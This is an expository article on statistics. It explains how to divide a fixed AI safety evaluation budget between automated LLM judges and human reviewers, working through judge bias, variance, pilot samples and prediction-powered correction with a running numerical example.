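# Dividing a fixed AI safety evaluation budget between cheap automated judging and costly human review

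## The choice between automated judging and human review

An AI safety evaluation estimates how often an AI system breaks a stated safety standard. The evaluator sends the system a set of prompts, collects the outputs and gets a verdict on each one. Verdicts can come from an automated judge, which is a model or classifier that scores each output for cents or less. They can also come from human reviewers, who read the outputs and apply the standard themselves, at a cost of dollars per output. With a fixed budget, the evaluator gives up many automated verdicts for each human one, and has to decide how to divide the money.

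*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses both automated judging and human review. The test starts with 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and privacy violations. Eight AI systems receive these requests both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of crafting prompts to get past a system's safeguards. The test aims to estimate the share of outputs that break the safety standard over a stated distribution of prompts. An ensemble of language models judges each output by checking for a refusal, decoding any disguised text, and scoring how far the response condones the hazard and how far it helps with it. The ensemble then uses these scores to classify the output as violating or not.

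To measure this judge's accuracy, the benchmark's developers had people label 859 responses and compared their verdicts with the judge's. A paired sample like this, in which people and the judge score the same items, gives the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. Sensitivity, the share of true violations that the judge flags, was 83.6%. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, was 37.9%. The developers had tuned the ensemble to miss few violations, knowing that this tends to raise the number of false alarms.

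*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) provides compact notation for the budget problem. The cheap score, G, costs c_g per item, and the reference score, H, costs c_h. H need not come from a person, since a large model can serve as the reference for a small one. Experimental designers would call G and H two fidelities of the same test, where a higher fidelity is closer to the truth and costs more.

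### Noise and bias

A score can be wrong because of noise or bias, and buying more measurements reduces only the noise. Noise variance, written σ², is the average squared difference between a measurement and its long-run mean. Averaging n independent measurements divides this variance by n. Bias, written b, is the difference between the long-run mean and the true value, and averaging does not change it.

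*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's bias can be much larger than the noise in its scores. In the study, five language models judged one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10. One judge gave the answers of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 8.39, while another gave them 5.99. No judge's 95% interval for that model was wider than ±0.27. More questions would have narrowed these intervals without reducing the 2.4-point gap. The comparison reveals only disagreement among judges, so it cannot detect a bias that all five share.

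Some work on judging budgets assumes that the automated judge has no systematic bias. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) model a judge whose scores scatter around the true quality of each item, so that enough repetitions recover the truth. They focus on scatter that is heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance differs from one measurement, item or condition to another. In their example, the variance of a judge's score is about 0.0001 for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and about 10 for an answer about effective leadership. Pass-or-fail verdicts are also heteroscedastic. If failures count as 1 and acceptable outputs as 0, a single verdict has variance θ(1 − θ) at a failure rate of θ, which is 0.09 when a tenth of outputs fail and 0.25 when half do. In *Truncated Variance Reduction*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016) let both noise and cost vary across test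 conditions, and also let the experimenter pay for a lower noise level.

### A running example

In an illustrative evaluation, the true failure rate is 10%. A human label costs $5 and is always right. A judge label costs $0.05, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. These prices are plausible. Saha and colleagues use $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 or less for a model's, and $0.05 leaves room for a judge that makes several model calls per item. Prompts and outputs are free and unlimited in this example, so the budget pays only for verdicts, each on a newly sampled output.

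### Price times variance

Suppose first that neither instrument has any bias. A budget B buys B/c measurements at price c, and their average has variance σ² ÷ (B/c), or

error = cσ²/B.

The budget affects the errors of automated judging and human review in the same way, so the method with the smaller product of price and variance has the smaller error at every budget. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, trace this rule to a 1964 book on computer simulation by Hammersley and Handscomb, which treated efficiency as inversely proportional to variance times labour. Glynn and Whitt support the rule with a limit theorem for large budgets.

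Under these assumptions a mixture gains nothing. Let a share w of the budget go to instrument 1 and the rest to instrument 2, and let the evaluator weight the two averages in the best possible way. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, then adds up:

precision = B × [w/(c₁σ₁²) + (1 − w)/(c₂σ₂²)].

This is a straight line in w, so it is highest when all the money goes to one instrument. That holds only if the two instruments score separate items. When both score some of the same items, evaluators can use the human labels to correct the judge's scores, and splitting the budget can then work better than spending it all on either instrument.

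In the running example, cost times variance is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 for a human label. The judge flags 13% of outputs, so its figure is 0.05 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 0.0057. For the same money, judging therefore gives an estimate with about one-eightieth of the variance. If the judge were unbiased, there would be no reason to pay for human labels.

### What bias does to the rule

The judge does have a bias, and the two error rates determine it. With sensitivity s and false positive rate f, a judge reports on average

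sθ + f(1 − θ).

In the example, the judge flags 85% of the true failures (s = 0.85), which adds 8.5 points to the reported failure rate, and 5% of the acceptable outputs (f = 0.05), which adds 4.5. The reported rate is therefore 13%, 3 points above the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. The bias changes sign at a true rate of f/(f + 1 − s), which is 25% for this judge. A system that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 5.8% of the time, and one that fails 40% of the time would appear to fail 37%.

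By the same formula, the MLCommons judge, with a false positive rate of 37.9% and a sensitivity of 83.6%, should report a failure rate of at least 37.9%, because it would flag that share of responses even from a perfectly safe system. Maple and colleagues report an overall rate of 18.65% under attack, so the error rates measured on the 859 labelled responses cannot have held across the full run. This may be partly because those responses came from only 15 of the hazardous requests and from a different set of systems.

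High agreement between a judge and human reviewers does little to rule out bias in the reported failure rate. The judge in the example agrees with human review on 94% of items (8.5% of all items are failures it catches, and 85.5% are acceptable outputs it passes), but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, outside extreme cases, a judge with an agreement rate of r can have any bias up to 1 − r in either direction. At 94% agreement and a true failure rate of 10%, one judge could catch only 40% of failures, raise no false alarms and report a failure rate of 4%. Another could catch every failure, wrongly flag one in fifteen acceptable outputs and report 16%.

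Adding bias to the error takes one more term. The mean squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias, so for the judge

error = b² + c_gσ_g²/B,

while for human review, which has no bias in this example, it is still c_hσ_h²/B. Setting the two equal gives the budget at which they tie:

B* = (c_hσ_h² − c_gσ_g²)/b².

For budgets below B*, automated judging is more accurate despite its bias, because an estimate from so few human labels varies too much. Above B*, human review is more accurate, and its advantage grows with the budget. With the example's numbers, B* is (0.45 − 0.0057)/0.0009, or about $494, which buys about 99 human labels. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error.

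| Budget | Human labels | Typical error, human review alone | Judge labels | Typical error, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 6.7 | 2,000 | 3.1 |
| $494 | 99 | 3.0 | 9,880 | 3.0 |
| $2,000 | 400 | 1.5 | 40,000 | 3.0 |
| $10,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 200,000 | 3.0 |

The values in the judge's column hardly change as spending increases, because after the first hundred dollars nearly all of the judge's error is bias. An ordinary confidence interval does not reflect this bias. At $494, the judge's 95% interval runs from about 12.3% to 13.7% and already excludes the true value. At $10,000, the interval is only ±0.15 points wide around the same wrong estimate.

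B* is very sensitive to the judge's bias, which is squared in the formula. A judge with a bias of one point instead of three would remain more accurate than human review up to a budget of roughly $4,450, or 890 human labels. The bias depends on the unknown failure rate, so the crossover does too, and the better choice at a given budget can differ from one system to the next. If the system in the example failed 20% of the time, the same judge would be off by only one point, and human review would become more accurate only at a budget of nearly $8,000.

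### Why perfect labels still scatter

Even with 99 labels from an infallible reviewer, the estimated failure rate has a typical error of three percentage points, all of it from which prompts and outputs happened to land in the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions, which gives a pass-or-fail average the standard error √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the true rate and n is the number of items. With 99 labels and a true rate of 10%, the average sample holds about ten failures, and a sample with four or sixteen would be unremarkable. Only labeling more items can reduce this part of the error, because it doesn't depend on how carefully each item is reviewed.

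Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from differences in a system's answers to the same question. Several measurements suggest that the choice of prompts matters a lot in safety tests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models, each prompt 20 times with varying random seeds and sampling temperatures (which control how random the outputs are). Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts drew the same verdict all 20 times. For those prompts, the 19 extra runs added no information about the failure rate. However, the models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks.

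Repeated answers sometimes vary more than questions do. Zhu and colleagues found far more variance between questions than between repeated answers on MT-Bench, but on MindEval, which simulates mental health support and tests the same skills in every scenario, repeated answers varied more for four of the five models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions in tests of correctness and typically found more noise from repeated answers than from the choice of questions. This does not contradict Larsen's result for a single failure rate, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty that the two models share.

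With n prompts and K outputs per prompt, the variance of the average is the between-prompt variance divided by n, plus the within-prompt variance divided by nK. In both cases, if each label costs the same and new prompts are available, the evaluator does best to raise n and keep K at one. Scoring the same output again usually helps even less than drawing another output for the same prompt. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of three commercial models, drawing new responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges on old ones.

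Calculating the $494 threshold requires the judge's bias and both noise variances, none of which an evaluator knows at the start. Judge scores alone can't supply these values, since a reported rate of 13% could mean a true rate of 10% with this judge or 13% with a perfect one. Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) states that if every judge keeps some bias, the true score can't be identified without further information. Evaluators therefore have to spend some of the budget on human labels before they can tell how good the judge is. How to split the budget depends on how many labels that takes and how to combine them with the judge's many cheap scores while correcting for its bias.

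## Defining the target and running a pilot

The first human labels an evaluator buys form a pilot, a small paired sample used to plan the rest of the spending. The pilot must measure different things depending on the target, which may be an average failure rate, a difference between two systems, a verdict on whether a system stays under a limit, or the condition in which a system fails most.

### How the target changes the design

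When the target is an average failure rate, the judge's bias shifts the estimate by its full amount, so the evaluator needs enough human labels to measure that bias.

A difference between two systems is easier to estimate. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, its false alarms cancel, and the measured difference is s − f times the true difference, or 80% of it in the running example. Sending both systems the same prompts also reduces noise. Across many tests of correctness, Wang finds that the variance of a paired difference is about θ(1 − θ) per question, half the variance with unpaired samples. For two systems that each fail about 10% of the time, pairing would halve the number of labels needed for a given precision.

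When the goal is to decide whether a system's failure rate exceeds a limit, the precision needed depends on how far the true rate is from the limit. If a system fails 10% of the time, an evaluator needs 144 human labels to bring the standard error down to half that distance when the limit is 5%, and 3,600 when it is 9%. The judge's bias changes the verdict only if it moves the estimate across the limit. Used alone, the judge's reported rate of 13% gives the right verdict for a limit of 20% but the wrong one for a limit of 12%, and having the judge score more outputs would not correct this.

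An evaluator searching for the worst condition doesn't need precise estimates for conditions that are clearly safe, so the money should go to the few that might be worst. The highest observed failure rate also tends to overstate that condition's true rate. If 20 conditions all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets 100 labels, the highest observed rate will be about 16% on average. An evaluator who reports that rate needs to check it with fresh labels from the same condition.

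### What to measure

The pilot should record both prices and, for every paired item, both scores and the condition it came from. The table lists the quantities that can be estimated from these records. For each quantity, it gives the true value in the running example and the typical error of an estimate from 200 randomly drawn paired items, the burn-in size that Angelopoulos and colleagues use.

| Quantity | True value | Typical error with 200 items |
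|---|---|---|
| Variance of human scores | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| Average squared disagreement, (G − H)² | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| Correlation between G and H | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 8 points |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1.6 points |
| Judge's bias | 3 points | 1.7 points |

For pass-or-fail scores, the squared disagreement is the share of items on which the judge and the reviewer differ. The squared correlation, about 0.51 here, determines how much using the judge can save once its scores are corrected with human labels.

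If the pilot's estimate of the bias is off by one typical error, the evaluator will believe the bias is 1.3 or 4.7 points, and will conclude that human review beats the judge above a budget of about $2,600 or $200. The true crossover is $494. The pilot itself costs $1,010, more than twice that, so an evaluator with only a few hundred dollars can't find out whether the judge is good enough. With a larger budget, the pilot's labels can also count towards the final estimate if the items were drawn at random.

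### Where the variance comes from

To separate the sources of variance, the evaluator needs some repetition in the pilot: two outputs for some prompts, and two reviewers for some outputs. Three calculations then give the components:

- Half the average squared difference between two reviewers' scores of the same output is the variance from reviewers.
- Half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, read by different reviewers, is the variance from outputs and reviewers together.
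- The total variance of single scores, minus the second figure, is the variance from prompts.

Suppose that reviewers sometimes make mistakes, unlike in the running example. The total variance is 0.09, two reviewers disagree on 2% of outputs, and two outputs for the same prompt get different verdicts 6% of the time. Reviewers then contribute 0.01 of the variance, outputs 0.02 and prompts 0.06.

This calculation treats reviewers' mistakes as independent from item to item. But a strict reviewer is strict on every item, and adding more items from the same reviewer won't average that out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using toxicity ratings in which the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the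 simulation ignored this grouping and 2,500 when it kept it. A pilot should therefore record who gave each label and spread the items over several reviewers.

Automated judges can be analysed in the same way. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In simplified form, the variance of the average score over N items, M judges and R runs of each judge is

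σ²_item/N + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_run/(NMR).

The second term measures how much judges differ in overall strictness, and the third measures how much they disagree about particular items. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and the item-by-judge term for 16.7%. Rerunning the same judge and rewording its instructions each accounted for less than 0.5%.

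The judge term doesn't contain N, so buying more items doesn't change it. Messing shows the effect on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. At 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge with one set of instructions contained the whole panel's average only 78% of the time, and coverage was higher with fewer comparisons.

A pilot with three judges can't precisely estimate the variance between judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, warns that variances estimated from three models or four prompts are highly uncertain. If judges' average scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. The ranking of the sources of variance is more reliable than their estimated sizes. In Messing's data,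 the judge-related terms together made up 68% to 83% of the variance, whichever judge was left out.

### When a second rating is worth buying

A second rating of the same item partly repeats the first. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that ratings of the same item have in common, measures how much. K ratings of one item are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

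ratings of separate items. In the example with fallible reviewers, two ratings of one output have an ICC of 0.08/0.09, or 0.89, and are worth 1.06 separate ratings. Labels on two outputs for the same prompt have an ICC of 0.67 and are worth 1.2. Labels on two new prompts are worth two.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how much information repeated ratings from automated judges add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and no number of reruns could have raised that above two. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the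 same pattern in human ratings, where rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

Second ratings can still be the better purchase in some cases. One is when the items themselves are expensive, as with long agent runs. If an item costs c_item to produce and c_h to rate, two ratings per item beat one when

c_item/c_h > 2 × (variance between items)/(variance between ratings of the same item).

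With the figures above, the right-hand side is 16, so at $5 per rating an output would have to cost more than $80 to produce.

If the target is a paired comparison between systems, sampling several outputs per prompt can also help, because most of the noise comes from the systems' own outputs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a standard error of about 6 points for an unpaired difference, 4 points for a paired one, and 1 to 2 points when each system's score is also averaged over repeated outputs.

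Some evaluators want to know how closely a system matches the full distribution of human opinion on each item, which takes many ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make such comparisons more reproducible, with the total number of ratings held fixed. Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of ratings per item depends on the measure and the data. On DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people rated for safety, detecting a difference in the distribution of ratings took at least 1,000 ratings, with 100 per item. On the toxicity data, one rating per item was best for measuring accuracy against the majority label.

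### What labels cost

Published prices for human labels differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per hate-speech label from crowdworkers and $0.001 from GPT-5.2. Marking errors in generated text takes longer, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a price of about $0.50 per output for crowdworkers and $0.0036 for o3-mini.

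Experts cost far more than crowd workers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 3,069 scores and preferences in time worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes $500 an hour and five minutes per label for medical experts, or about $42 per label. The running example's $5 falls between crowd and expert prices.

An automated judge isn't always much cheaper than human review. For a sentiment-labelling task, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted model but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 that three crowd labels cost. Quoted prices for human labels can also be too low, because evaluators pay for labels they later discard. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), counting the workers whose answers were discarded raised the price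 of 100 crowd-labelled examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The pilot should therefore record the cost per usable label.

### How small pilots fail

The 200-item pilot in the table contains about 20 failures. If the system fails only 1% of the time, the same pilot contains two on average, and none at all 13% of the time. With two failures, the estimated sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a judge that catches 85% of failures would catch both, and so score 100%, 72% of the time. Dividing the sample by condition causes the same problem at higher failure rates. If a tenth of outputs fail, 200 items spread over ten conditions contain only two failures per condition on average.

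Reducing the typical error in sensitivity to five percentage points requires about 50 failures. At a 1% failure rate, finding that many takes about 5,000 human labels, or $25,000 at $5 each. Those labels would cost about $415 at the hate-speech price and over $200,000 at the medical price.

Estimating sensitivity requires reviewing outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because sensitivity also depends on the failures the judge missed. With the running example's judge, about one in seven flagged outputs would be a real failure, but a reviewer would read about 630 passed outputs for each missed failure, at a cost of more than $3,100.

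### Planning with uncertain variances

Evaluators also use pilots to decide how to divide labels among strata, which are groups of items such as hazard categories. The standard rule gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the price per label. Using raw pilot estimates in this rule can produce a very poor allocation. A pilot with 15 labels from a stratum with a 1% failure rate has an 86% chance of finding no failures. In that case, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule gives the stratum no labels in the main study.

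Mendelson and Elliott (2026), in *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity*, choose the split that minimises the final variance, averaged over what remains uncertain after the pilot. They assume that the noise variance within a stratum grows as a known power of some quantity already recorded for every item, such as a company's size. In simulations with 15 pilot items per stratum and 500 in the main study, their method's splits varied less from pilot to pilot. In one highly skewed population, the number of items given to the first stratum had a standard deviation of 19 across pilots, compared with 50 under the standard rule adapted to use the same recorded quantity.

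The adapted rule had 21% to 29% more error than the Bayesian design in the skewed populations where noise grew fastest with size, but only 1.4% more on the log revenues of real US charities. On the untransformed revenues, it did slightly better than the Bayesian design. Assuming the wrong power greatly increased the error in some cases, such as when the design assumed that noise grew with the square of size but the noise did not depend on size, which more than tripled the error. The model also assumes normally distributed scores, so pass-or-fail labels would need a different version.

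*Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (Weltz, Fiez and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find the best condition, or all conditions above a threshold, when the noise levels are unknown. The method starts with a burn-in, using half of it to estimate the average result in each condition and the other half to estimate the variances from the squared differences between new results and those averages. The burn-in continues until each variance estimate is within 50% of the true value. The search then favours measurements that are more informative relative to their noise.

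Let κ be the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. A search that treats every measurement as equally noisy can need up to κ times as many measurements as the best possible design. Weltz and colleagues prove that their method replaces this factor with an added number of measurements that grows as κ²d², where d is the number of parameters that describe the conditions.

Even as an added cost, κ²d² can be large. With κ = 20 and d = 10, it comes to 40,000 measurements, which would cost $2,000 with judge labels or $200,000 with human ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the burn-in is worthwhile only if the search would otherwise take more than about κd² measurements, or 2,000 here. The proof also assumes that the experimenter knows upper and lower limits for the variance, and that averages and variances are both simple functions of the conditions' features. The method therefore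 suits long searches with a cheap judge better than small human pilots. It is less useful for pass-or-fail labels, because the failure rate determines their variance.

Unell and colleagues try to make a small pilot more informative by choosing which items people label. Their method, Metric Match, first has several other models score every item. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the evaluator can afford to label and keeps the one in which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its correlation with them over the full set. Human reviewers label only that subset.

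Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, with 5 to 50 labels each, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation between judge and reviewers by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with 50 labels the two were about even.

Metric Match can help an evaluator decide early whether a judge is worth developing further. It is less suited to measuring the judge's bias, because it selects items for how well they reproduce a correlation, and a judge's scores can correlate well with reviewers' scores even when every one is too high. To correct the judge's average, the evaluator still needs to draw items at random or with known probabilities.

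## Splitting the budget at a fixed rate

The simplest way to combine automated and human scores is for the judge to score every item and people to review a random fraction of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues call any rule that gives each item a probability of human review an annotation policy. Under a fixed-rate policy, every item has the same probability, p. This requires no information about individual items, which an evaluator would need to raise p for those the judge is likely to get wrong.

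### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the judge scores T items and people review n of them, chosen at random. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over all T items, averages the differences H − G over the n paired items, and adds the two:

estimate = (mean of G over all T items) + (mean of H − G over the n paired items).

The second average estimates the human mean minus the judge's mean, so adding it removes the judge's bias. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as people review a random sample of the items, though a worse judge makes it noisier.

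The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = Var(H)/T + Var(H − G) × (1/n − 1/T).

The first part would remain even if people reviewed all T items, while the second arises because they review only n. In the running example, the judge agrees with human review on 94% of items, but the gain from using it is modest. Var(H) is 0.09 and Var(H − G) is about 0.059, so measuring the judge's bias to a given precision takes about two-thirds as many human labels as measuring the failure rate directly.

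### Weighting the judge

The correction works better if the evaluator gives the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = (mean of H over the paired items) + λ × (mean of G over all items − mean of G over the paired items).

With λ = 1 this is the first formula rearranged, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *PPI++* (2023) added this weight to prediction-powered inference so that a poor judge could not make the estimate worse than human labels alone. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and the one with the lowest variance is

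λ = Cov(H, G)/Var(G),

which is the slope of a regression of human scores on judge scores. For pass-or-fail scores, the slope is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed ones. In the running example these are 65.4% and 1.7%, so λ is 0.64.

Suppose the judge scores 4,000 outputs and flags 13% of them, and people review 400. By chance, the judge flagged 14.5% of those 400, which is 1.5 points too many. People find failures in 11% of the 400. The untuned formula subtracts all 1.5 points and gives 9.5%. But about a third of flags are false alarms, so 1.5 extra points of flags suggest only about one extra point of real failures. The tuned formula subtracts 0.64 × 1.5 points and gives 10.0%.

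With the best weight, the variance simplifies to

variance = Var(H) × [ρ²/T + (1 − ρ²)/n].

The squared correlation ρ² is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores can predict. Sampling error from the predictable part averages out over all T items, while error from the rest averages out over only the n items that people review. To get a 95% interval, the evaluator estimates ρ² and the variance of the human scores from the n items with both scores, uses them to calculate the variance of the estimate, and extends the interval 1.96 times the square root of that variance on either side of the estimate.

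Survey statisticians have long used this design, which they call double sampling. In *Note on the Double Sampling Method*, Kono credits J. Neyman with the 1938 theory and asks when double sampling is more accurate than simple random sampling for the same total cost. In *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, Ahmed and Bonham apply it to plant surveys that combine direct measurements with an indirect method.

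*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the idea to language systems. The cheap scores came from formulas such as ROUGE, which counts the words an output shares with a reference text. Correcting these scores with crowdworkers' judgments cut costs by only 7% to 13%, partly because the two correlated weakly on individual outputs. The correlation was 0.31 for one question-answering system, even though the average scores of whole systems correlated well.

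The other reason was disagreement among the crowdworkers. If γ is the variance from annotators divided by the real variance between outputs, the human labels are worth

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

times as many labels without the cheap score, where ρ is the correlation with the average of many annotators. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could at most have halved the number of labels.

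The evaluator has to estimate λ from the paired sample, and the estimate can be poor when there are few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) addresses this by shrinking the estimated weight towards a more stable target and widening the interval to reflect the weight's uncertainty. The accompanying software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare failures, because a sample of 15 may well contain none.

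### The best split

Each item costs c_g to judge and, with probability p, another c_h to review. A budget B therefore buys T = B/(c_g + p·c_h) items, of which n = pT get a human label. Substituting these into the variance gives

error × B = Var(H) × (c_g + p·c_h) × (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/p).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on p. One, pρ²c_h, rises with p, and the other, (1 − ρ²)c_g/p, falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best fraction for human review:

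p = √[(1 − ρ²)c_g / (ρ²c_h)].

With this fraction,

error × B = Var(H) × (√[(1 − ρ²)c_h] + √[ρ²c_g])².

The best fraction does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should buy more of both kinds of score in the same proportion. The fraction is lower when the judge is cheaper or correlates more closely with human review.

Human review alone has an error × B of Var(H)c_h. Comparing the two expressions, with r = c_g/c_h as the price ratio, shows that the judge is worth paying for only if

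ρ² > 4r/(1 + r)².

The judge needs a ρ² above 0.04 if its labels cost a hundredth as much as human labels, and above 0.33 if they cost a tenth as much.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best fixed rate for the untuned estimator. Let D be the average squared disagreement, (H − G)². Then

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × D/(Var(H) − D)],

provided that D is less than c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(H). Otherwise people should review everything. D includes the square of the judge's bias because this version divides the corrections by the expected number of paired items, pT, instead of the actual number. The difference is small here, since D is 0.060 and Var(H − G) is 0.059. The proviso is slightly too generous to the judge, because it compares the split with a design that sends every item to people but still pays for judging. Set against human review with no judge at all, the untuned split in the running example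 saves money only if D is below about 0.0865, instead of 0.0891.

The table shows what it costs in the running example to estimate the failure rate with a typical error of one percentage point.

| Design | Share of items people review | Judge scores | Human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review alone | 100% | 0 | 900 | $4,500 |
| Both, untuned (λ = 1) | 14% | 4,540 | 642 | $3,440 |
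| Both, tuned (λ = 0.64) | 9.8% | 4,960 | 487 | $2,680 |

The untuned split saves 24% and the tuned split saves 40%. Human review alone becomes more accurate than the judge alone at a budget of $494, while the tuned split does so at about $292. However, $292 pays for only about 53 human labels, which would contain around five failures, too few to estimate λ well.

Human labels still account for 91% of the spending in the tuned design. At the best split, their share of the spending equals their share of the variance, so an evaluator can check a design by comparing the two. If human labels take half the money but contribute 90% of the variance, the evaluator should buy more of them.

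An evaluator doesn't need to know the best fraction exactly. In the running example the best fraction is 9.8%, but reviewing 5% or 20% of items raises the cost of a given precision by only about 4%. A correlation estimated from a pilot of 200 items is typically off by 0.08. An error of that size would lead the evaluator to review about 8% or 12% of items, which adds less than 1% to the cost. A larger mistake, such as reviewing only 2%, raises the cost by 26%.

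*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and applies it to its own experiments, which used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, for reference labels. The experiments used reference labels for 5% of items, fewer than the rule recommended, but still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every item with GPT-5. That cost ratio is not comparable with the 40% in the running example, which compares designs with equal precision.

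*Causal Judge Evaluation* also considers using one set of reference labels to calibrate the judge for several systems. The best ratio of reference labels to judge scores per system then grows with the square root of the number of systems, so it is twice as high for four systems as for one. Sharing labels works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on all the systems.

The running example treats outputs as free. If each output costs c_item to produce, as with long agent runs, the evaluator should add c_item to c_g in the formulas and compare the result with human review at c_h + c_item. At $0.50 per output, the tuned saving falls from 40% to 20%. At $5 per output, the saving disappears, because the judge can contribute only by scoring extra outputs, and each one costs as much to produce as a human label. If outputs are free but limited in number, the evaluator should have the judge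 score all of them and spend the rest of the budget on human labels.

### How much a judge can save

A judge that costs a hundredth as much as a person saves only 40% because even a free judge would save only 51%. With unlimited judge scores, the term ρ²/T vanishes and the variance becomes Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n. Each human label then reduces the variance as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge, or 2.04 in the running example. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores and randomly selected items, no unbiased estimator can do better than this.

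The next table gives the saving from the tuned split for different correlations and prices.

| ρ² | Free judge | Judge at 1/100 of the human price | Judge at 1/10 of the human price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4% | none |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12% | none |
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 71% | 47% |

Once a judge costs a hundredth as much as a person, a higher correlation is usually worth more than a lower price. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. At a price ratio of 1/100, the formula still gives a 12% saving when ρ² is 0.2, but that leaves little room for the cost of building the judge or for errors in estimating λ.

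Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the reference is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the evaluated model's outputs that pass the test. In that case, the judge can at best double the value of each human label. They interpret this as a limit on evaluating frontier models, because a new model is often better at the task than the older model that judges it.

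In a safety test, the ceiling applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures. Suppose a tenth of outputs fail, and the judge flags all of them along with another tenth of outputs that are fine. Half of its flags are then wrong, and ρ² is 0.44. The ceiling is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system has failures, with ε below 1, each human label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. The judge in the running example makes six mistakes for every ten failures, so its ceiling is 3.3, well above the 2.04 it achieves.

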